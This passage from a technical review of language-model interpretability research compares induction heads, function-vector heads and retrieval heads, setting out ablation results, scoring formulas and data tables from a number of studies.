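$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$$

Training changes $a$ at a rate proportional to $(1 - abc)\,bc$. If all three start at 0.1, this expression is about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1 and $a$ is still 0.1, it is 0.9, or 90 times as large. Each part improves slowly while the others are poor, and then all of them speed up together. The change can therefore be abrupt without any sudden event in training.

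In the same experiments, several of the eight heads in the second layer became induction heads, and they were highly redundant. Accuracy stayed at about 98% whether Singh and colleagues removed the strongest one or kept only that one. Ablating heads one at a time can therefore make induction heads look less important than they are as a group.

For models trained on ordinary text, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a simple rule for the timing. If each training update uses $B$ sequences of $C$ tokens, induction heads begin to form after about

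$$N = T \times B^{0.63} \times C^{0.38}$$

tokens, where $T$ is a constant. Doubling the number of sequences raises $N$ by about 55%, and doubling their length raises it by about 30%. The size of the model made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. What the text contained did matter: when only 30% of the training passages included a repeated pair of tokens, the heads did not form.

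This weakens one part of the 2022 argument. Olsson and colleagues trained most of their models on the same tokens in the same order. If timing depends on the data and training set-up but hardly at all on model size, their models should all have changed at about the same point. The models' agreement is then weaker evidence that induction heads cause learning from the prompt than agreement among 34 independent models would be.

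### Two measures of in-context learning

The fall in loss is one measure of in-context learning. The other is few-shot accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly after seeing a few examples of a task. Olsson and colleagues described both and chose the fall in loss because it does not depend on a choice of tasks. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) argued in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* that the two need separate names. They call the fall in loss the "token-loss difference" and reserve "in-context learning" for few-shot performance.

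The measures can diverge because copying helps much more with one than the other. In a novel, names and phrases recur, so a model that copies well will predict later tokens better. But after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" the right answer is "Cairo", which is not in the prompt. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) calls tasks like this abstractive, and tasks whose answer is in the prompt extractive.

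Ordinary training data contains many opportunities for copying. Şahin and colleagues counted the tokens that completed a pair already seen in the same stretch of text, such as the second "Dursley" in "Mrs Dursley … Mrs Dursley". These made up 31.7% of a 41.7-billion-token training set. A measure that averages over all tokens therefore gives copying a lot of weight.

When they calculated the token-loss difference using only tokens that could not be copied in this way, the sudden rise during training disappeared, even in a model trained normally. The abrupt change that Olsson and colleagues observed seems to have been mainly a change in the ability to copy.

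### Function-vector heads

If copying cannot produce "Cairo", some part of the model must pass on the information that the task is to name capitals. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that do this. Their main example was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, and their tasks included giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating words. For each task they took three steps:

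1. They ran the model on many prompts with correct examples and averaged each head's output at the last token. The words differ between prompts, so the average should mostly keep what the prompts have in common, which is the task.
2. They shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrated the task.
3. They ran the model on a shuffled prompt, replaced one head's output with its average from the first step, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

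This is activation patching with an averaged output. Write $\tilde{p}$ for a shuffled prompt, $y$ for the correct answer and $\bar{a}_h^t$ for the average output of head $h$ on task $t$. The effect of the head on that prompt is

$$P(y \mid \tilde{p},\ a_h := \bar{a}_h^t) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

For instance, if the patch raises the probability of "cold" as the opposite of "hot" from 0.10 to 0.16, the effect is 0.06. A head's score is its average effect over prompts and tasks, and the highest-scoring heads are the function-vector heads.

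Todd and colleagues then took the ten highest-scoring heads in GPT-J and summed their average outputs for a task. The result is the function vector for that task:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \text{top } 10} \bar{a}_h^t$$

They added this vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-J then performed the task on more than half of the questions. A larger model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, did better still when they used its top 100 heads:

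| Model | Prompt | Accuracy without the vector | Accuracy with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | No examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J | Shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | No examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | Shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These are averages over six tasks and include only questions the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples. The vector therefore recovers much of an ability the model already has.

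The effect also appeared in ordinary sentences. After a phrase such as "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", the antonym vector raised the share of completions containing the antonym from 0.3% to 67.7%. Adding a vector in the late layers had much less effect. Todd and colleagues concluded that the vector triggers a computation in later layers and does not simply contain the answer.

These heads resemble induction heads in that, at the end of a few-shot prompt, they attend mainly to the answers in the examples, which are the tokens that followed earlier questions. But not all of them show the induction pattern on other repeated text. The patching experiments showed that the heads' outputs can induce a task. They did not show how much a model depends on these heads when its examples are intact, which would require removing the heads to test.

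### Removing one kind of head and keeping the other

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They used 26 tasks to identify function-vector heads and 19 others to test the effects of ablation. In each model, they classified the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores as induction heads, and the 2% with the highest function-vector scores as function-vector heads. That gives about 20 of each kind in the largest models, which have 1,024 heads.

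Induction heads and function-vector heads were mostly separate. Seven models had no head in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. In most models, however, the function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90% to 95% of all heads, and the induction heads ranked similarly high on function-vector scores.

This relationship makes a simple ablation hard to interpret. When Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of heads in order of score, removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy the most. Removing induction heads also reduced it more than removing random heads did. That could mean induction matters for few-shot tasks, or that some of the removed heads also carried function vectors.

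They therefore repeated the ablations. When removing induction heads, they kept any that were also among the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads now hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still hurt it badly, and the difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind had a similar effect.

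The order was reversed for the token-loss difference. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed as model size increased. In the smallest models, removing either kind had about the same effect as removing random heads. This is hard to reconcile with the strong effects that Olsson and colleagues found in small models, though the two studies used different models and chose heads differently.

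The half of the exclusion experiment that removed function-vector heads is more informative. Yin and Steinhardt removed function-vector heads outside the top 2% for induction, and the models still lost much of their few-shot accuracy. The other half protected the function-vector heads, including any that also perform induction, so it cannot show that induction in those heads is useless for few-shot tasks.

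Some function-vector heads suppress the right answer. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied candidate heads in three Pythia models on tasks where the model had to infer a rule about pairs of numbers. Some heads, which Wang calls writers, supported the correct label, and others, called cancellers, suppressed it. Zero-ablating the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task. Mean-ablating them had effects ranging from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 7.4.

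In one of the six cases, removing the writers lowered the log-probability advantage of the correct label by 0.25 nats, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it almost unchanged. The damage from ablating a whole group is therefore a net figure that can hide large opposing effects. The models were not good at these tasks. In this case, the intact model's accuracy was 54.6%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

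### Do function-vector heads grow out of induction heads?

Induction heads may still matter for few-shot learning if models need them early in training to develop function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt examined seven Pythia models at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the other direction.

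They offer two conjectures. The first is that induction is a stepping stone that a head abandons once it has learned something that works better. This does not explain the function-vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout training. The second is that these heads perform both functions, and that their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. But if function vectors depended on induction in this way, removing heads with little induction behaviour should do less harm, and it did a lot.

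Şahin and colleagues tested the stepping-stone idea by changing the training. Their method, Hapax, ignores the model's errors on any token that it could have predicted by completing a repeated pair, so training rewards copying much less. They trained a model with a billion parameters this way and another normally. After 5,000 steps, the normal model could continue a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time, and the Hapax model 13.3%. A third model, trained while ignoring the same number of tokens chosen at random, scored 93.5%, so learning from fewer tokens does not by itself explain the difference.

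The Hapax model formed far fewer strong induction heads than the normal model. Only one of its 128 heads ever had a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in the normal model, and there was no abrupt change. It still learned abstractive tasks at about the same point in training as the normal model. It averaged 19.5% accuracy across 34 such tasks, against 20.6% for the normal model. When the examples never included the correct answer, the Hapax model scored 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%. Some of the normal model's success had come from copying answers that happened to be in the prompt.

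Function-vector heads also developed in the Hapax model, and its abstractive performance depended on them. This kind of learning therefore does not require many strong induction heads to form suddenly. Weaker matching may still contribute, because the training reduced matching without eliminating it. The main comparison used one training run of each kind, though a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

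An experiment that tried to strengthen induction supports the same conclusion. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) gave models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters extra practice at copying by mixing short sequences of random tokens, each repeated once, into the training text. This increased induction activity but did not reliably improve few-shot results. Among the largest models, the one trained only on natural text did best on simple function-like tasks.

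Sabry and Belz also found that removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer hurt few-shot performance more than removing random heads. This does not contradict the results with exclusions, because heads chosen for their induction scores may include some that also carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt set out to control for this overlap.

### How the effects depend on position

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same split between the two measures in newly trained models of up to 3 billion parameters. They also measured how ablation changed the loss at each position in texts of 4,096 tokens. After the first few tokens, the increase in loss from removing function-vector heads was larger early in the text and then levelled off, whereas the increase from removing induction heads kept growing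 with position.

This helps to explain why the token-loss difference favours induction heads. Subtracting one loss from another cancels any damage that is equal at both positions. Suppose that the ablations had these effects:

| Model | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2.80 | 2.40 | 0.40 |
| Without function-vector heads | 3.10 | 2.70 | 0.40 |
| Without induction heads | 2.85 | 2.60 | 0.25 |

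In this invented example, the function-vector heads matter more at both positions, yet only removing the induction heads changes the measure. Real effects are less clear-cut, but a head can have a large effect on the token-loss difference without being the most important one for predicting later tokens. In the standard 3-billion-parameter model that Kapl and colleagues trained, function-vector heads remained more important than induction heads even late in the text.

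The balance was different in two less common designs. A "grown" model starts with a few layers and duplicates some of them during training, and a "looped" model runs the same layers more than once. In both, removing induction heads eventually hurt predictions of later tokens more than removing function-vector heads did. Induction heads also contributed more to few-shot performance than in the standard model, although function-vector heads still contributed the most.

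### What survives of the original hypothesis

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues showed by ablation that induction heads produce most of the fall in loss in small attention-only models, and their account still holds for those models. Induction heads also contribute to the fall in larger models, but the evidence does not support extending the account to few-shot learning in general.

Few-shot tasks that consist of copying are an exception. Bajaj and colleagues gave Llama and Qwen models lists of 14 letters in random order. Each list except the last was followed by an exact copy, and the model had to copy the last one. Removing induction heads reduced performance more than removing random heads. This is learning from examples, but the answer is already in the prompt, and the model has to find it and repeat it in order.

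Induction also seems to be especially valuable early in training. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) examined models that had some training on natural language before their main training. This earlier training reduced perplexity ($e$ raised to the average loss) by 45% after 10 million words of the main training, but by only 1% after 300 million. Transplanting just the induction circuit into an untrained model gave about 80% of the benefit at 30 million words. The advantage is temporary because models without the earlier training learn the same circuit from the data.

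The importance of a single induction head varies between models, even for plain copying. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) removed the highest-scoring induction head from each of several small models and compared the damage with that from removing random heads. The effect was clear in OPT-125M and Pythia-160M, smaller in Pythia-410M, and weak or statistically insignificant in the GPT-2 family, although all these models had heads with high induction scores. The kind of redundancy that Singh and colleagues observed could explain the weak results. Removing the feed-forward block in the same layer did as much harm as removing the head, or more, so copying depends on more than attention.

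## What are retrieval heads, and what shows that they retrieve?

A retrieval head copies requested information from the context into a model's answer. Suppose a long report gives a project's budget on page 40, and a user asks what the budget was. While the model writes out the figure, its retrieval heads attend to the figure on page 40. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) named these heads and found that they make up a few per cent of a model's heads. When enough of them are disabled, the model can still answer fluently, but it makes the answer up.

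Later studies found retrieval heads in newer models too. Many of these heads resemble induction heads. Models differ in how well they perform without their retrieval heads.

### The needle test and the retrieval score

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, an experimenter hides one relevant statement (the needle) in a long irrelevant text (the haystack) and asks the model about the needle. Greg Kamradt published the test in 2023. In a trial on OpenAI's GPT-4, recorded in *LLM Context Length Testing*, Kamradt placed a fact at 15 depths in texts of 15 lengths, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. In the longest texts, GPT-4 began to miss facts between 10% and 50% of the way through.

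One of the needles that Wu and colleagues used is a tip for visitors to San Francisco: "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day". They chose needles that had nothing to do with the haystack and that the model could not guess from its training. As the model wrote its answer, they checked every head at every token. A head copies a token if it meets two conditions:

1. The position that gets the most attention from the head lies in the needle.
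2. The token at that position is the one the model generates next.

If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set that head $h$ copied, the head's retrieval score is

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. It misses the tenth if, when the model generates that token, the head attends mainly to the haystack or to a different needle token.

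Wu and colleagues tested each model in about 600 trials, placing each of three needles at 10 positions in texts of 20 different lengths, from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. They averaged each head's scores and called it a retrieval head if the average exceeded 0.1. Very different heads can have averages near this low threshold. A head that copies one token in ten on every trial averages 0.1, and so does a head that copies the whole needle on one trial in ten. To tell such heads apart, Wu and colleagues also recorded the share of trials in which a head copied at least one token, which is 1 for the first head and 0.1 for the second.

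Like the induction score, the retrieval score does not measure what a head writes. It also counts only literal copying, so it may miss heads that retrieve by meaning, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out.

### A small and stable set of heads

Wu and colleagues tested models from four families: Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5. In all of them, most heads copied little or nothing:

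| Average retrieval score | Share of heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45% to 73% |
| Between 0 and 0.1 | 25% to 52% |
| Above 0.1 | 3% to 6% |
| Above 0.5 (included in the row above) | 0.1% to 0.8% |

At 3% to 6%, a model with 1,024 heads, such as Llama 2 7B, has about 30 to 60 retrieval heads. At most about eight of them copy more than half of the needle on average.

The strongest retrieval heads are active whatever the text. In a version of Llama 2 7B trained further on texts of up to 80,000 tokens, 12 heads copied at least one token in every context tested, as did 36 heads in a Yi model. Weaker heads respond only to certain content. In the needle sentence about San Francisco, some heads copied tokens throughout, while others copied only at a phrase such as "in Dolores Park".

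Retrieval heads also stay largely the same after further training. The heads' retrieval scores in the original Llama 2 7B correlate at 0.84 with those in the version trained on long texts. The correlation is 0.87 between Qwen1.5 and its chat version, and 0.91 between Mistral and Mixtral, a larger model probably built from it. The original Llama 2 reads at most about 4,000 tokens, so its retrieval heads formed before it had any training on long texts.

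The correlations between model families are all below 0.05, but two families could use the same retrieval mechanism and still show no correlation. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 19 in layer 16 of one model has no particular counterpart in a separately trained model.

### What fails without them

To test whether the heads matter, Wu and colleagues ablated them in order of retrieval score, highest first. In the long-text Llama 2 model, ablating the top 20 cut the needle-test score to 63.6, compared with 94.7 after ablating 20 random heads. With the top 50 ablated, about 5% of all heads, every model in this experiment scored below 50 on the test.

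The models made three kinds of error. In incomplete retrieval, the answer mentioned the sandwich but left out Dolores Park. This began when the ablation reached heads with scores above 0.4, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the weaker heads left in place could each copy only part of the needle. As the researchers ablated more heads, the model hallucinated more often, recommending the beach or the Golden Gate Bridge. In wrong extraction, the model answered with something irrelevant from the haystack.

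Intact models sometimes fail too, and their retrieval heads behave differently when they do. When a model extracted the wrong information, the heads attended to the wrong part of the text. When it hallucinated, they attended mostly to the first tokens of the input, as heads do when nothing matches. This links the heads to errors that occur without any intervention, but it does not show whether the errors start in the heads. A retrieval head may attend to the first token because earlier layers gave it a query that matched nothing.

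Wu and colleagues then tested an instruction-tuned Mistral model with 7 billion parameters on more realistic tasks. For document question answering, they had GPT-4 write questions about single paragraphs from recent news articles. They also used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. On each of these two sets, the model answered in two ways, by writing out its reasoning in steps or by giving only an answer.

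| Task | Intact | 50 retrieval heads ablated | 100 retrieval heads ablated | 50 random heads ablated | 100 random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions (F1, word overlap with the correct answer) | 55.7 | 47.5 | 32.3 | 56.7 | 55.4 |
| GSM8K, with steps (% correct) | 45.1 | 22.1 | 2.0 | 34.4 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K, answer only (% correct) | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| MMLU, with steps (% correct) | 43.6 | 26.1 | 24.8 | 37.6 | 29.3 |
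| MMLU, answer only (% correct) | 57.0 | 57.2 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 54.2 |

The news questions give the clearest result, because ablating random heads did almost no harm. On GSM8K, which tests step-by-step reasoning, ablating 100 random heads more than halved the score, so a large part of the loss from ablating retrieval heads there, but not all of it, is specific to them.

Wu and colleagues conclude that when a model answers without writing out its steps, it relies mainly on stored knowledge and hardly needs retrieval heads. The MMLU results support this, but the GSM8K results cannot, because the intact model solved only 2.5% of the problems without written steps, so its score could barely fall when retrieval heads were disabled.

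One of their examples gives prices for shorts, trousers and shoes and asks for the total cost of three pairs of each. With 100 retrieval heads ablated, the model left out the shoes, as one would expect if it could no longer retrieve information from the question. Less expectedly, it also calculated three times $16.50 as $59.10. The ablation removed a tenth of the model's heads, so it may have damaged more than retrieval, although this model often made mistakes on such problems when intact.

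### Retrieval and induction

Induction heads and retrieval heads both copy from earlier text. An induction head does so when a prefix repeats, such as at the second "Mrs", whereas a retrieval head does so in response to a question, whose answer may be thousands of tokens away. Wu and colleagues compare the two mechanisms but treat them as different.

The needle test does a poor job of separating retrieval heads from induction heads. Once the model has written "eat a sandwich in", an induction head that matches the last few tokens will attend to "Dolores" in the needle. "Dolores" is also the next token of the answer, so the head meets both conditions for copying. The model only has to find the needle from the question at the start of the answer, and even there the question usually repeats some of the needle's words.

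*HeadMem* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap between retrieval heads and induction heads. It scored each head by how strongly the words of a question, processed without the document, matched the position of the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 16 heads with the highest scores had an average induction score of 0.195, compared with 0.023 for the others. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.70 across all 1,024 heads, and 0.45 in a Mistral model. An average of 0.195 is far below the maximum of 1, so these heads either do more than continue repeated sequences or continue them only in part.

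In Qwen2.5 7B, the selected heads mostly attended to the words that matched the question rather than to the tokens just after them. A head with this attention pattern can locate the relevant sentence, but it cannot supply the answer by copying the token it attends to.

The heads also do more than match literal words. Ma and colleagues tested questions that shared no words with their needles, including some that required the model to know an association between two things. They used Llama's 16 heads to select 2,048 tokens from texts of about 8,000, and gave the model only those. It scored 34.8%, about the same as with the whole text (31.7%), but only 9.0% when a standard keyword search selected the same number of tokens. In texts of 128,000 tokens, the score with the heads' selection fell to 5.5%.

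A model may have separate routes for copying exact text and copying meaning. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes induction heads that copy single tokens from others that copy whole words as units of meaning. Ablating the token-copying heads made models paraphrase text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. Heads that support a paraphrase would score low on Wu and colleagues' retrieval score, because the token a head attends to would often differ from the one the model writes.

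### Retrieval heads in newer models

In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) looked for retrieval heads in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The needle was a passphrase of five random characters, hidden in text from old books. Bayram's simplified score measures whether a head attends most to the needle at the point where the answer begins. By this measure, 4.1% of heads in Llama 2 were retrieval heads, 4.6% in Llama 3.1, 7.5% in Qwen2.5 and 8.5% in OLMo-2.

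Bayram then ablated all the retrieval heads in two of the models. OLMo-2 went from recalling every passphrase to recalling none, while Qwen2.5 still recalled 58%. Ablating the same number of random heads had no effect on either model. Qwen2.5 may have other heads that can take over, or the test may have missed some of its retrieval heads. OLMo-2's drop to zero is also partly due to strict scoring, which counts an answer with four correct characters out of five as a failure.

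On a harder mix of tasks in texts of 32,000 tokens, Ma and colleagues found a smaller but still specific effect. Ablating their 16 heads in Llama 3.1 cut its score from 82.5 to 54.4, while ablating 23 random sets of 16 heads from the same layers gave a median score of 79.3. In Qwen2.5, the score fell from 71.5 to 44.1, below the result for every random set.

Retrieval is less concentrated in some models. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, computed the original retrieval score for Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Olmo-3. A small group of heads stood out in each, but the scores were more spread out in Qwen3 and Olmo-3, where they lowered the threshold for counting a head as a retrieval head to 0.05. They suggest that when retrieval heads are ablated in these two models, the remaining heads can partly make up for them. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) also reports that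 few heads retrieve strongly in two Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters. These heads were mostly in the later layers, and their scores hardly changed between documents.

Bayram tracked when retrieval heads formed in OLMo-2, using copies of the model that its developers had released from many stages of training. The earliest copy examined, from after 84 billion tokens, already had about 100 retrieval heads. The number stayed near that level until about 2,000 billion tokens, then rose quickly to between 300 and 449. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 87 heads that Bayram counted in the finished model. Because the count depends on the length of the test texts and on the threshold, the sudden rise is more informative than the number of heads at any stage.

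Bayram's paper provides the most specific evidence about how these heads work. Most open models represent position with rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair rotates at its own speed. A head in OLMo-2 has 64 pairs, and the eight slowest rotate by less than 3 degrees over 4,096 tokens. How well a query and key match on these eight pairs therefore hardly depends on the distance between the two tokens, so the pairs are suitable for finding a needle anywhere in the text.

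When Bayram set these 16 slowest numbers to zero in the 30 highest-scoring heads of OLMo-2, recall fell from 100% to 88.5%. Zeroing the 32 slowest numbers reduced it to 17.5%, whereas zeroing 32 random numbers left it at 98%. Zeroing the 16 slowest numbers in other heads from the same layers had no effect on recall. Zeroing them in the retrieval heads raised perplexity on ordinary text by only 0.9%. The damage was less specific in Qwen2.5, where recall fell to 31% and perplexity rose by 10%.

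### Models with few attention heads

Some recent models replace most of their attention layers with state-space layers, which compress the preceding text into a fixed-size summary. These hybrids show how much retrieval depends on attention. When Zani, Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Contextual Sparsity as a Tool for Mechanistic Understanding of Retrieval*, disabled all the attention heads in RecurrentGemma-2B, the model failed the needle test completely, though the general quality of its text fell only modestly. Keeping two heads out of ten preserved nearly all of its retrieval.

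"Two out of ten" applies to each of RecurrentGemma-2B's eight attention layers, so the model kept 16 of its 80 heads. A follow-up paper, *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025), explains that the method keeps whichever heads have the most concentrated attention at the time, so the 16 may change. Michalak and Abreu normally restricted the heads only while the model wrote its answer. When they also did so while the model read the text, accuracy fell to about 20%, even with mild restrictions. A few heads at a time can therefore be enough for writing the answer, but the model needs more of them while reading the text.

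Michalak and Abreu also edited the attention weights directly. With normal attention, RecurrentGemma-2B scored 50.3% on their needle test. When they removed all attention to the needle during the answer, it scored 3.7%. When they removed attention to everything except the needle, it scored 85.7%, so attention to the rest of the text had been lowering the score. When they kept attention only on the needle but gave all its tokens equal weight, the score was again 3.7%. The model must attend to the right part of the needle at each step, as the definition of a retrieval head implies.

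Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, converted Llama 3.2 1B, an ordinary transformer, into a hybrid. They ablated each of its 512 attention heads separately, measured the loss on a simple lookup task, and kept the 10 heads whose removal did the most harm. They replaced the rest with state-space components and trained the resulting hybrid to imitate the original. It reached 95% of the original's average score on tasks that rely heavily on retrieval, compared with 49% for a version with no attention heads. Both versions matched the original on tasks that mainly test knowledge. Because the whole model was trained further, the result shows that 10 heads can be enough for a model that has adapted to them, but not that the other 502 played no part in the original.

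Some heads that matter for lookup would fail the copying test. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025), Bick and colleagues describe a two-step mechanism, using a list of items such as "scallops:50" as an example. A "gather" head first collects the information in each line at the line break that ends it. When the model needs the number for scallops, an "aggregate" head attends to the right line break and takes the information from there. Neither head attends to "50" when the model writes it, so both would have a retrieval score of 0 on this task.

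### When other passages compete

In a standard needle test, the surrounding text is unrelated to the question, so little of it competes with the needle for attention. The database company Chroma describes the test as a simple word-matching task that does not represent how people use long contexts. In practice, a model often has to find the right passage among others on the same subject.

In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) mixed one passage that contained the answer with many that did not. Some of the others were misleading because they were on the same topic. The rest were random passages from Wikipedia or repeated filler about green grass and blue sky. They kept the length of the text fixed and varied the share of misleading passages. In one test of Qwen2.5 7B with texts of 128,000 tokens, the first 10% of misleading passages caused 58% of the total loss in accuracy.

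Their explanation relies on softmax. Let $\Delta_e$ be the gap between the attention scores of the right passage and the filler, and $\Delta_h$ the smaller gap between the right passage and the misleading ones. Each misleading token then gets $r = e^{\Delta_e - \Delta_h}$ times as much attention as a filler token. If the other passages together take most of the attention and a share $p$ of them is misleading, the attention on the right passage, relative to a text with no misleading passages, is about

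$$\frac{1}{1 + p(r - 1)}$$

Gao and colleagues measured the gaps on retrieval heads in Llama 3.1 8B. The right passage scored 7 to 10 points above the filler but only 2 to 3 above the misleading passages. The average difference between the two gaps was 5.83, which makes $r$ about 340. The right passage then keeps about 23% of its former attention when $p$ is 1%, 3% when $p$ is 10%, and 0.3% when $p$ is 100%, so most of the loss has occurred by the time $p$ reaches 1%. The model's accuracy falls less steeply, since it can still answer correctly when the right passage gets little attention.

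The account also fits the results Gao and colleagues got by removing passages. As they shortened the text from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by about the same amount whether they removed mainly misleading or mainly random passages. Removing misleading passages helped more only once almost none of them were left.

A more direct test did not support the account. Making softmax sharper should shift attention towards the passage with the highest score, but when Gao and colleagues did this in Llama 3.1, accuracy fell whatever share of the passages was misleading. They attribute the drop to the model having been trained with ordinary softmax. Sharpening attention only in the retrieval heads would be a better test, because it would leave the other heads as they were in training.

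## Do different tests find the same retrieval heads?

Different tests for retrieval heads identify partly different sets of heads, even in the same model. Wu and colleagues' retrieval score counts how often a head attends to the token the model is about to copy. Other researchers have measured how strongly a head attends from the question to the relevant passage, how much its output favours the right answer, or whether it is copying at a single step. A head can do well on one test and badly on another, so in practice "retrieval head" means a head that passed a particular test.

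Even small changes to a test change which heads it identifies. Bayram compared the simplified score mentioned earlier with a stricter one that measures attention from the answer's tokens back to the needle. The Jaccard similarity of the two lists, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was 47% in OLMo-2 and 22% in Qwen2.5. For lists of equal length, this means that about 64% and 36% of the heads on each list were also on the other.

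The number of retrieval heads also depends on the test and the definition. In OLMo-2, Bayram counted between 81 and 95, depending on the lengths of the test texts. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, always takes the top 5% of heads by attention from the question to the evidence. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) instead counts a head as a retrieval head on a given prompt if the correct answer is among the ten tokens that its output favours most, regardless of where the head attends.

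### Attention from the question to the passage

To find heads that locate a passage without copying from it, Zhang, Yin and colleagues proposed another score in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*. They give a model some documents followed by a question, and they know in advance which documents are relevant. If $q$ is the set of token positions in the question and $D^*$ the set of positions in the relevant documents, the score of head $h$ is

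$$\text{QRscore}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i \in q}\ \sum_{j \in D^*} A^h_{ij}$$

If the four tokens of a question put 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 of a head's attention on the relevant document, the head's score is their average, 0.25. The model does not have to write an answer, and no token has to match. Zhang and colleagues average the score over many questions and call the highest-scoring heads QRHeads. As few as 70 questions about long chat histories were enough to find them.

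In Llama 3.1 8B, masking the top 32 QRHeads made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the top 32 literal-copying heads had a much smaller effect, even though those heads were selected using the needle test.

Zhang and colleagues also used the heads as a search tool. They split a long text into chunks, ranked the chunks by the attention they received from the question in 16 QRHeads, and gave the model only the highest-ranked ones. To correct for chunks that attract attention whatever the question is, they subtracted the attention each chunk received when the question was "N/A". They tested this on questions about chat histories and on claims about books, in texts of 90,000 to 120,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B did over 10% better on both than when it read the whole text.

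A model can find the right chunks and still do poorly on the task. On the claims about books, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters ranked 94.6% of the relevant chapters among its top five, close to the 98.2% of a 70-billion-parameter model. But with those chapters to read, the small model scored 24.4% on the claims and the large one scored 74.1%.

The same ranking method works for web-style search, where a fast keyword search often finds candidate passages and a slower system re-ranks them. Zhang and colleagues re-ranked 200 passages per question and measured quality by nDCG@10, which rises towards 100 as the relevant passages move to the top of the first ten results. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average score was 38.4 for the keyword search, 48.5 after re-ranking with all the model's heads, and 49.7 after re-ranking with QRHeads. With the 70-billion-parameter model, asking it to write out rankings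 of small batches scored higher than QRHeads (51.9 against 50.1) but took more than 200 rounds of text generation.

A further comparison shows how much the choice of heads matters. It used Llama 3.1 8B and passages in random order:

| Heads used for ranking | Re-ranking (nDCG@10) | Relevant chat messages found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 random heads | 37.5 | 59.8 |
| All heads | 42.8 | 73.2 |
| 16 literal-copying heads | 43.4 | 81.5 |
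| 16 QRHeads, found with needle tests | 46.8 | 83.4 |
| 16 QRHeads, found with realistic questions | 47.5 | 85.6 |

For re-ranking, the new scoring rule produced most of the improvement over literal copying, and realistic questions added less than a point. For the chat messages, the rule and the questions contributed about equally.

### Attention to the wrong passages

The QRHead score ignores how much attention a head gives to irrelevant documents. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, compare the relevant document with others that look similar. If $s^+$ is the attention that the question gives to the relevant document and $s_1^-, s_2^-, \dots$ the attention it gives to the others, a head's contrastive score is

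$$\frac{e^{s^+/t}}{e^{s^+/t} + \sum_i e^{s_i^-/t}}$$

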